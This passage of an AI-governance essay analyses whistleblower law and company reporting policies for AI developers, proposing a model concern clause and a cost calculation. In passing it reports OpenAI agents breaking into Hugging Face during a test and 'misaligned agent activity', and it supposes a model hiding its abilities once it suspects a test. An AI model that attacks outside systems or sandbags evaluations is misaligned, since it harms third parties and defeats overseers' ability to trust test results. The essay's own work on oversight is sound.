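Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote soon after the firings that he had no firm opinion on them because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. In a post that Nolan quotes, he said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He said a disclosure to an outside safety organisation was "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be, but that this didn't make the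 firings right.

His description of the law matches SB 53's list of recipients, which leaves out private evaluators. A contract with the company doesn't obviously make an evaluator a covered recipient. METR's staff were investigating an incident at OpenAI's request, but they weren't Korbak's managers or fellow employees, so what he told them probably wouldn't count as an internal report.

The researchers might have a better claim if they had reported a violation or a qualifying danger to their own managers and that report contributed to their dismissals. It isn't known whether any of their internal complaints met that standard. Arguing that a model's reasoning should stay visible may be good safety advice without being a report of a violation or a specific danger.

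Bullock didn't explain in the post why the law probably shouldn't go further, but there are good reasons for caution. Anyone can set up an AI safety organisation. Such a group may have poor security or take money from a competitor, and it has no public duty to keep what it learns confidential. If the law protected every disclosure to these groups, an employee could hand over a company's most valuable designs and argue afterwards that her concern was reasonable.

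Turner, Scorah and Koch raise the opposite concern about the dismissals, that a developer under voluntary oversight shares what it wants and hides the rest. They point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in September called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea, and that its president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after the signing.

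They also cite OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. It has since disclosed a good deal, and by early October had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". But it did so under heavy criticism for earlier delays, which supports their view that outside pressure was necessary.

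A company may not act on a concern that employees raise internally. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A regulator, or an evaluator with the right access, might have taken the warning more seriously. Employees reporting a suspected violation to a regulator would also have had clearer legal protection.

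This argument gives strong reasons why evaluators need information that managers haven't selected, but weaker reasons for protecting disclosures to any private group, because evaluators can get unselected information in other ways. A law could give them the right to interview staff alone and protect only what staff say in those interviews. Or it could protect reports to evaluators that a government has approved and that meet security standards. Either approach would address many of the worries about secrets while still reaching people who understand the models. Until such a law passes, an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator depends mostly on her employer's promises.

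### How staff can tell authorised sharing from a report

When a company hires an evaluator, it authorises some of its staff to share information with that evaluator. For METR's first risk report, for example, four developers let METR see non-public evidence, and METR wrote a private report for each of them. Each developer could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the public report. An employee who helped METR within those terms was doing her job, even if the information she shared was embarrassing.

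The engineer makes an outside report when she gives an evaluator information that her company hasn't authorised her to share. The same evaluator may receive both authorised information and outside reports from her, for example if the company hires the evaluator to review the new model's hacking tests and makes her the evaluator's contact.

| What she does | Has the company authorised it? |
|---|---|
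| Answers a question about the tests by saying she can't find the results | Yes, because the question is within the review |
| Shows the evaluator, without being asked, the odd logs from the same tests | Probably, unless she may only answer questions |
| Explains the logs by describing the design of an unreleased model | No, unless someone approves it |
| Sends the logs to a different evaluator that has no contract | No |

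She could move from the first row to the third within one phone call. A general ban on unauthorised disclosure wouldn't help her, because she needs to know what the company has authorised. The policy, or a letter to each contact, could say something like this:

> You are our contact for this evaluator until 30 June. You may answer its questions about how we tested the new model, and show it anything in the review folder, including results that reflect badly on us. You may also raise problems it hasn't asked about and correct anything we have told it that you believe is wrong. Don't discuss unreleased models without written approval from the head of security, who will reply within two working days. Use your company account. If you are unsure whether you may share something, ask first. We won't treat the question as misconduct.

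The permission to correct the company's statements is probably the part a developer would resist most. Without it, the engineer might have to stay silent in a meeting while her manager wrongly told the evaluator that every test had been run. The two-day limit keeps a manager from blocking an awkward disclosure by never answering the request.

The company should also specify which apps staff may use and whether they may turn on disappearing messages. Security teams have good reason to want a record of what leaves the company, and it also protects an employee who followed her instructions. Friendships between researchers at different organisations complicate this, because social conversations can turn to work. The policy could allow staff to discuss published research with anyone but share non-public details only through the approved account.

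Before she shows the evaluator the logs, the engineer should also find out what it will do with her concern. The evaluator might have to tell her managers, or it might be free to go to the board without naming her. If its contract resembles METR's arrangement, it could use her evidence to reach its conclusions but might need the company's consent to publish that evidence.

A company that punishes someone for a disclosure should tell that person in writing which disclosure it was and which rule it broke. It can do this privately, without repeating the secret. Korbak says he received his explanation only verbally. His former colleagues who still talk to METR know that OpenAI objected to something, but they can't learn from the public statements what to do differently.

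## Reports to the press and the public

An outside evaluator might agree with the engineer about the odd logs but still need her company's consent to publish them. A journalist doesn't need that consent, which is why public disclosure is attractive and why companies fear it. Most schemes that let staff go straight to an authority set further conditions for protecting those who go to a newspaper.

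### Why the press usually comes last

Suppose the engineer tells a reporter that her company released a model without testing its hacking ability, and the day after the story appears, a colleague finds the test results filed under the model's working name. If she had written to the attorney general instead, she could send a short correction, and that would probably end the matter. A newspaper can also print a correction, but many readers will never see it, and some customers may already have left.

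A news story also reaches people she would never choose to tell. If it reports that nobody at the company knows how well the model can hack, some criminals might try hacking with it.

Readers can't easily check the story either, because they have only the reporter's account and the company's denial. An authority can demand the release records and question the head of evaluations. A careful reporter can find a second source or ask an expert about the logs, but she can't inspect the release records herself.

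These are good reasons to put the press last when a report contains confidential facts, but they are weaker when it contains only an opinion. If the engineer writes in a newspaper that her company releases models too quickly, she reveals nothing that attackers could use, and readers can judge her argument for themselves.

They also assume that some authority can deal with the problem. California has an authority that can act on the missing test if SB 53 required that test, but perhaps none that can act on the odd logs. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has even less reason to write to a regulator, because no regulator can slow it down. She needs legislators to pass a new law, and they are more likely to pass one if voters are worried.

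### OpenAI's exit agreements

Publicity worked in the 2024 dispute over the contracts OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on governance and forecasting, announced his resignation that April on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth by doing so.

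According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, people who signed the agreement could never criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The terms were hard to challenge because almost everyone who had seen them had promised not to mention them.

The news site Vox published an investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from it, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provisions for taking back equity, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved them. Anthropic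 began removing similar terms from its severance agreements in June.

That July, whistleblowers filed an SEC complaint about OpenAI's agreements. No result has been announced in more than two years, so the press was much faster. But the agreements were an unusually good subject for a newspaper. Reporters could read the contracts and understand them without technical knowledge, and publishing the terms did not help attackers. OpenAI could also correct most of the problem with a memo. A story about a missing hacking test would have few of these advantages.

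AIWI cites a commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, which noted that OpenAI's promises didn't change the law that had allowed such agreements. Publicity also didn't release Kokotajlo from the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so although he had kept the right to criticise OpenAI, he still couldn't reveal its secrets.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo helped organise the open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously, and the only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

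1. The company won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
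4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

Under the third principle, the engineer could publish an article criticising her company's release schedule without reporting to anyone first. If she wanted to publish the odd logs, the fourth principle would apply. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should raise concerns through it "initially". Until then, staff should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

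A company that quoted the first half of that bargain in support of an internal-first rule would be misreading the letter, because the process the signatories had in mind already includes recipients outside the company. They may have meant that every report should go to the board, the regulators and the independent organisation together, or that staff should choose among them. On either reading, a regulator could learn about the logs on the first day. The signatories agreed to put the public last, which is compatible with reporting to the other three in parallel.

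Their condition is also hard to satisfy. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI, in its reply, pointed to an anonymous hotline, a safety committee, office hours with its leaders and question sessions with the board. All of these are internal. OpenAI's current policy comes closer to meeting the condition, because it lets staff go to authorities and directs them to the California Attorney General's hotline, but it offers no route to an independent organisation.

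The signatories didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long it can run before it counts as having failed. An employee might decide after a week that the process has failed, while her employer could insist a year later that it was going well.

### The European and British tests

Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects someone who goes public if she first reported to an authority, whether or not she also reported internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the feedback period. Reporting only to the company isn't enough, although OpenAI's summary for its EU staff could give the impression that it is.

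She can skip these steps if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". She can also skip them if reporting to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation or is unlikely to succeed, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

If the engineer worked in Paris and wrote to the EU's AI Office on 1 February 2027, she could therefore go to a newspaper in early May, or in early August if the office had good reason to take longer. To go in February, she would probably have to argue that the danger was imminent. A missing test result is weak evidence of that. She would have a much stronger case if the team had run the test, found that the model could break into hospital networks, and released it anyway.

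British law has no fixed waiting period. A worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain, so selling the story would generally cost her the Act's protection. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them.
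- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy evidence.

Even then, the disclosure must be reasonable. A tribunal considers, among other things, who received it, how serious the problem is, and what the employer did or could have been expected to do about an earlier report. It also considers whether the worker followed the company's reporting procedure when she made that earlier report, so even a concern policy that can't stop her from reporting outside the company can affect whether she wins her case. If she emails her manager on Monday, she meets the first condition, but a tribunal might well find it unreasonable for her to call a journalist on Tuesday.

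For an "exceptionally serious" failure, she doesn't have to meet any of the three conditions, but the disclosure must still be reasonable and she must believe it is substantially true.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the right to freedom of expression, which binds Britain as well as every EU country. Its leading case is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case, and his office dismissed him. The Court said that people should normally go to a superior or a competent authority first and turn to the public only as a last resort. But Guja had no effective alternative, and he won. The Court weighed six things:

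- whether he had another effective channel;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether it was authentic;
- the harm to his employer;
- his motives;
- the severity of the penalty.

In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the Court applied this test to the case of Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a care company in Berlin. She had complained repeatedly to her managers about a staff shortage before she filed a criminal complaint, and the company dismissed her. The Court ruled in her favour even though prosecutors had dropped the criminal case. Heinisch had gone to prosecutors rather than a newspaper, but the judgment shows that earlier internal reports can help a whistleblower's case, and that a state may have to protect whistleblowers from private employers as well as public ones.

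*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is more useful for AI because the reported conduct was lawful. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax arrangements of its multinational clients. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European Court of Human Rights decided by 12 votes to five that this violated his freedom of expression. He didn't have to complain to PwC first, because the arrangements were lawful and part of its normal business, so his managers had nothing to correct. The Court also accepted that information about lawful conduct can be of public interest if the conduct is open to criticism or a matter of serious public debate.

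An employee who objects to her company's strategy for building powerful AI could make the same argument, since her managers chose the strategy and already know about it. But she would have to persuade a court that the value of her disclosure outweighed the harm, which would be difficult if she had published attack code. She might also wait a long time for a ruling, as Halet did when he won more than ten years after handing over the documents.

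### The weaker position in the United States

No general federal law protects private-sector staff who go to the press. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't protect them, because the Act lists the recipients of protected reports and the media aren't among them. SB 53 and New York's section 740 don't list the press either.

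Some government employees have more protection when they talk to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights, because no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure. A tester at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, might have more protection for telling a newspaper about a dangerous model than an engineer who helped build it would, as long as no statute barred the disclosure.

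State courts may help a little. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn's view that about 45 states have public-policy exceptions to employers' usual freedom to dismiss people. He thinks these could cover a valid warning about a catastrophe even if nobody has broken the law, but he was describing warnings to authorities rather than to the press or the public.

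An American engineer who talks to a reporter therefore depends mostly on her employer's promises for protection. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a promise like the one in the letter's fourth principle.

### Speaking out after leaving

In 2026, several AI researchers avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning before they spoke. Jacob Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic on X in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). On 5 October he told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Stan's *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (2026) reports that Coxon testified voluntarily, while Alex Turner, formerly of Google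 DeepMind, and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned with an essay in *The Atlantic*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to adopt the slow planning and layers of backup used at nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

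A duty of confidentiality continues after an employee resigns. Former employees can give opinions, discuss published facts and describe their working lives in general terms, but they usually can't publish a model's design or its secret test results. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully. His reported testimony gets little more specific than this, and the public can't verify it without the internal records he would be least free to release.

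Federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence, even when they are made to a government body such as the council. A witness who wanted to report a trade secret would therefore need a private session rather than a public hearing. A subpoena would help the witness answer the charge that he chose to break his contract, but it wouldn't protect everything he might say.

The public record rarely shows whether these people raised their concerns internally first.

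| Person | How they went public in 2026 | Internal report first? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Essay in *The New York Times*, February | Unknown |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | Social media post about a Pentagon deal, March | Unknown |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Essay in July, testimony in October | Yes, about a Pentagon deal, by his account |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Posts in September, testimony in October | Unknown |
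| David Robinson, OpenAI | Essay in *The Atlantic*, October | Unknown |

ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reports Hitzig's resignation, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports Kalinowski's. Someone listed as "unknown" may still have objected at work. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He must have had many chances to object, but whether he did isn't public.

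Turner was contesting a specific decision. He told the council that he sent Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Coxon may have had nothing comparable to report. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. A compliance team couldn't have investigated that fear, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself warned publicly about the dangers of the race.

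Coxon's warning may have had some effect. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down. But they were already under pressure. KSL's *Gambling with our lives* notes that nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed a letter in July calling for regulation and a slower pace, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning the day before Coxon's posts.

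The engineer's problem is harder to make public in this way because it depends on a fact from inside the company. If she resigned and wrote only that her former employer was careless, nobody would know to look for the hacking test. If she wrote that the test results were missing from the release records, she might reveal confidential information. But if the company promised a hacking test in its published framework and didn't mention one in the risk summary it published under SB 53, she could point to that gap without using anything she learned at work.

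## Rules that combine internal and outside reporting

A company's policy can fall between making the engineer finish every internal step and leaving her to work out the order alone. The company could ask her to report internally first but drop that request after a set date. It could also list situations in which she shouldn't wait, have her tell the company and an authority on the same day, or offer her independent advice before she decides.

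Most of these designs depend on a condition, such as imminent danger, and somebody has to judge whether it is met. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing whistleblower protections tend to cover only people who follow established reporting protocols. If a company's promise of protection works the same way, each condition it adds gives the engineer another way to lose that protection by mistake.

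### A preference with a deadline

Under this design, the company asks staff to report internally first and wait, say, five working days before they go elsewhere. Some security researchers give software companies time in a similar way. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven if attackers are already using it. The SEC's 120-day rule also combines an incentive to report internally with a time limit.

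A fixed waiting period can be applied without assessing anyone's motives, but people can still argue about when it began and what counts as a response. An employee could start the period with an email too vague to act on. A company could announce a review on the fifth day and claim it had responded. The period should therefore start with a report that identifies the problem, and only a fix or a reasoned refusal should count as a response. A refusal should also end the wait. If the engineer's manager tells her on Tuesday that nobody will run the missing hacking test, she gains nothing by waiting until the following Monday.

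The company could also use the time to disclose the problem itself. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out how that company investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour in its models. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. If the engineer's odd logs appeared in a report like these, she might have no reason to write to anyone. But the framework is voluntary, so the company could leave the logs out.

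### Reasons not to wait

A footnote in OpenAI (2026) says contract workers don't have to go to their own employer first in an emergency. It doesn't define an emergency, so the worker has to decide what counts as one, and the staffing firm could disagree afterwards. New York's exception for imminent danger has a similar weakness. Someone who dislikes a product could also call every launch an emergency. A fair test would be whether the employee had reasonable grounds at the time to believe the danger was urgent, whatever the company learns later.

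A conflict of interest is easier to check, because the release records usually show who approved what. Anthropic, for example, requires that a board member receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The weak point is whoever sorts the reports, who may be the officer. A company could also define a conflict so narrowly that approving the release didn't count as one. An employee could abuse the exception by accusing every manager in turn, but that would probably only give a director more reports to read.

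Likely retaliation is the hardest condition to judge. The EU Directive accepts it as a reason to go public without first reporting to an authority. A manager who would punish the engineer won't admit it beforehand, and even afterwards outsiders may be unable to tell whether the punishment was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, only weeks after she had opposed the launch of a product and warned about risks to children. OpenAI said the two were unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

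The employee therefore has to make this judgment herself, and many would qualify. At least 43% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had feared retaliation. An internal-first rule that excused everyone with a reasonable fear would be hard to distinguish from a preference for internal reporting. A company might as well adopt the preference, so that people don't have to prove they were afraid.

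### Telling the company and an authority together

The US Clean Water Act has a version of this design, although it covers lawsuits rather than reports by staff. A citizen who wants to sue a polluter generally has to notify the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency, and then wait 60 days. No leading AI developer appears to ask its staff to notify the company and an outside body at the same time.

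If an employee reports to the company and an outside authority at the same time, nobody has to decide whether the danger is imminent or the manager is honest. The authority knows about the problem from the first day, and the company can still fix it that same day. An employee with a securities concern would also gain Dodd-Frank protection, which she lacks if she tells only Compliance.

If a company requires employees to notify it whenever they report a concern to a regulator, they have to reveal their identity to their employer, and a dishonest manager gets the same chance to remove evidence as under an internal-first rule. An employee who expected a bad review could also abuse the rule by copying a regulator into an ordinary disagreement, so that any later criticism looked like retaliation. The exposure is the more serious problem, because a company can document poor performance, but an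 employee can't become anonymous again. Simultaneous notice works better as an option, and an employee's lawyer could send the company's copy without naming her.

### Independent advice before choosing

The engineer may not know whether the odd logs are worth reporting. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (December 2024) announced a service that lets people in her position anonymously ask independent experts to help them judge whether a development is concerning. AIWI, which now offers the service, says that it chooses the experts together with the person asking and that people can ask without revealing confidential information.

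She could ask an expert, for example, what he would check if a model wrote that it was probably in a test and then gave up. He might suggest a further test for her to propose at work, but he couldn't tell her whether this model had hidden its abilities, because he wouldn't have seen the logs. She needs a lawyer for the legal question, and if she suspects a violation, federal trade-secret law lets her show a lawyer more than she could show the expert.

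Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office could include an advice body to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They also think stress affects whistleblowers' decisions, and cite a study in which 13 of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry reported stress-related health problems. People under that kind of stress may need help even with a decision that seems simple.

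This design leaves the decision to the employee. A company could take that decision away by choosing the adviser and requiring the adviser's approval, which would turn the advice into another internal step. An employee could misuse the design by including secrets in a question to the adviser. A company can reduce both risks by letting employees choose their own adviser and telling them what to leave out of their questions.

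### What a wait costs

A simple calculation can illustrate when a required wait makes sense, but nobody has measured the quantities it uses at an AI company.

Suppose the company fixes a reported problem with probability *p*. An internal-first rule makes the employee wait *T* days before she reports outside, each day of unresolved danger costs *h*, and an outside report that proves unnecessary costs *c*. If the company would have fixed the problem, waiting avoids an unnecessary report and saves *c*. If it wouldn't have, waiting leaves the danger in place for *T* more days. On average, waiting saves *pc* and costs (1 − *p*)*Th*, so it is worthwhile only if

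*c* > (1 − *p*)*Th* / *p*

For example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that someone will use the untested model to do $10 million of damage. Then *h* is $10,000.

| Chance that the company fixes it | Wait | An unnecessary report must cost more than | With *h* at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 12.9*h* | $129,000 |
| 0.3 | 30 days | 70*h* | $700,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 days | 2.1*h* | $21,000 |
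| 0.3 | 5 days | 11.7*h* | $117,000 |

A 30-day wait is hard to justify before sending a confidential letter to an authority. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them. That is at least 500 tips per person, so they can't spend much more than half a day on the average tip. The letter could cost the company far more if it led to an investigation, but probably less than $129,000 if the company could answer by sending the test results. A mistaken newspaper story could easily cost more than that, so the same wait can be reasonable before going to the press.

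The employee has to guess *p*. AIWI suggests questions that would help her, including whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the issue, how the company has treated people who raised concerns before, and how independent the people who handle reports are. A difficult repair might also take longer than five days, in which case *p* would be lower for the short wait than for the long one.

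The model leaves out several other things:

- An internal report may expose the person who made it, and this cost arises even if the company fixes the problem.
- Someone may destroy evidence during the wait, so a later outside report would achieve less.
- An outside report may spread hazardous information, which would make an unnecessary report much more expensive. Leaving out the dangerous details removes most of this cost.
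- The freedom to report outside may raise or lower *p* itself, because it can make managers act sooner or make them more guarded.

The model also assumes that an outside report ends the danger immediately. If the authority succeeded only half the time, each threshold in the table would halve. If the authority never acted, waiting would do no additional harm, because the report would have no effect.

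### A model clause

Because the cost of a mistaken report depends so much on who receives it, a concern policy should treat the recipients separately. A developer could write:

> 1. We would like you to tell us about a problem first and give us five working days to fix it or explain why we won't. This is a request, and we won't penalise you for ignoring it. Don't wait if you think waiting could endanger people, evidence or your job, or if the people who would handle your report are involved.
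> 2. You may report a suspected violation or a serious danger to any government authority at any time, without telling us.
> 3. You may do the same with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, even if nobody has broken a law.
> 4. You may give an outside evaluator anything your written authorisation covers. To share more, ask us. If we refuse or don't answer within five working days, you may tell an evaluator under contract with us what kind of problem worries you, without revealing technical secrets.
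> 5. You may criticise us in public at any time. Give the press confidential information only if the law protects you, or if an authority has had your report for 90 days and neither it nor we have taken appropriate action. Even then, disclose no more than the public needs.
> 6. Leave attack code, biological protocols and ways around safeguards out of a first report to anyone. Send them later, through a secure channel, if a qualified investigator asks. Classified information must always go through an approved government channel.
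> 7. Reports about anyone who handles reports go to an independent director, and the person concerned won't see them.
> 8. These promises are part of your contract. You may consult your own lawyer before you choose where to report. Some laws, including New York's, may protect you only if you tell a supervisor first.

The third paragraph names the institutes because an employee might otherwise need a lawyer to find out whether they count as authorities. The fourth is necessary because broader promises about evaluators, such as the one in the White House accord that OpenAI's president signed, don't specify what staff may share. As Turner, Scorah and Koch note, President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", and an employee can't enforce a moral commitment in court.

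### Three test cases

Suppose first that the testing team has skipped the hacking test on a research model that the company doesn't plan to release. The engineer emails her manager on Monday, and he has until the following Monday to run the test or explain why he won't. Waiting adds little risk as long as the model stays on a few researchers' computers, so the request in the first paragraph is sensible. She should still check what the model is doing, because a model can do harm before its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. If this model is running as an agent with internet access, she has a good reason not to wait.

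In the second case, the engineer sees test results at four o'clock on Monday showing that a new model can break into hospital networks. The company plans to publish the model's weights at nine the next morning, and it can't take them back once people have downloaded them. A five-day wait would be useless. The clause lets her tell the company and the attorney general immediately, and she should tell both, because only the company is likely to be able to stop the launch by morning.

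But the clause lets her warn people without making anyone listen. Her manager might be on a plane, and the attorney general's staff might not read her message until Wednesday. The company should add a ninth paragraph:

> 9. If you warn us that a launch due within two working days could seriously harm people, we will not launch until the on-call safety lead has answered you in writing.

An employee who opposed every launch could misuse this, but the safety lead could answer a baseless warning in ten minutes. He could also approve a dangerous launch, but he would have signed the decision. The clause doesn't guarantee the engineer protection if she calls a journalist that night. The call might stop the launch, or it might alert attackers to what they could download at nine. The EU Directive might protect her if she could show an imminent danger from a breach of EU law, and the fifth paragraph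 preserves that right.

The third case is a complaint about the officer who receives complaints. The engineer learns that he has closed three reports about missing tests without asking anyone for the results. Under the seventh paragraph, her report goes to an independent director. That won't help if the officer also runs the hotline software and can read everything in it, so the form needs a box that the engineer herself ticks to send the report straight to the director. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit to a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. Someone could tick the box for a routine complaint to get a director's attention. The director could pass the complaint to Compliance, but should check with the person who filed it first, in case they had an unstated reason for ticking the box.

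### What the lawyers would say

A company's lawyer would probably object to the fifth paragraph because an authority may spend 90 days quietly investigating and be unable to tell the engineer anything. She might conclude that it had done nothing, give her evidence to a newspaper, and ruin both the investigation and the company's reputation. The company would have promised in her contract not to punish her. The lawyer might add that a developer can't work with people who may publish its secrets. OpenAI said after the October 2026 dismissals that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News.

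The point about investigations is good, and the company should change the paragraph. It could require the engineer to ask the authority before she publishes, and could extend the period to six months, the EU Directive's upper limit, if the authority replies that it is still working on the case. The argument about trust is weaker, because the law already lets staff take many secrets to officials in confidence, and an employee who has told both the company and an authority, then waited months, has shown some trust in them.

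A whistleblower's lawyer would have the opposite worry, that the clause sounds safer than it is. She might tell the engineer that a request from an employer feels like an order, and that a policy protects employees only as far as a court is willing to enforce it. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim those rights. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Even an enforceable promise might lead only to private arbitration, where the public would never learn what had happened.

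The eighth paragraph addresses part of this by making the promises contractual, as long as nothing else in the contract cancels them. The company should also agree that employees can take retaliation disputes to court. Sayidali and colleagues note that the pending federal proposals would bar agreements that force such disputes into arbitration. The lawyer would still be right that the engineer can't undo an internal report once her manager knows who made it, and no policy wording can change that. She should see the lawyer before sending the email if she distrusts her managers. If she trusts them and only wants someone to find the missing results, she loses very little by asking and may have her answer by the end of the afternoon.
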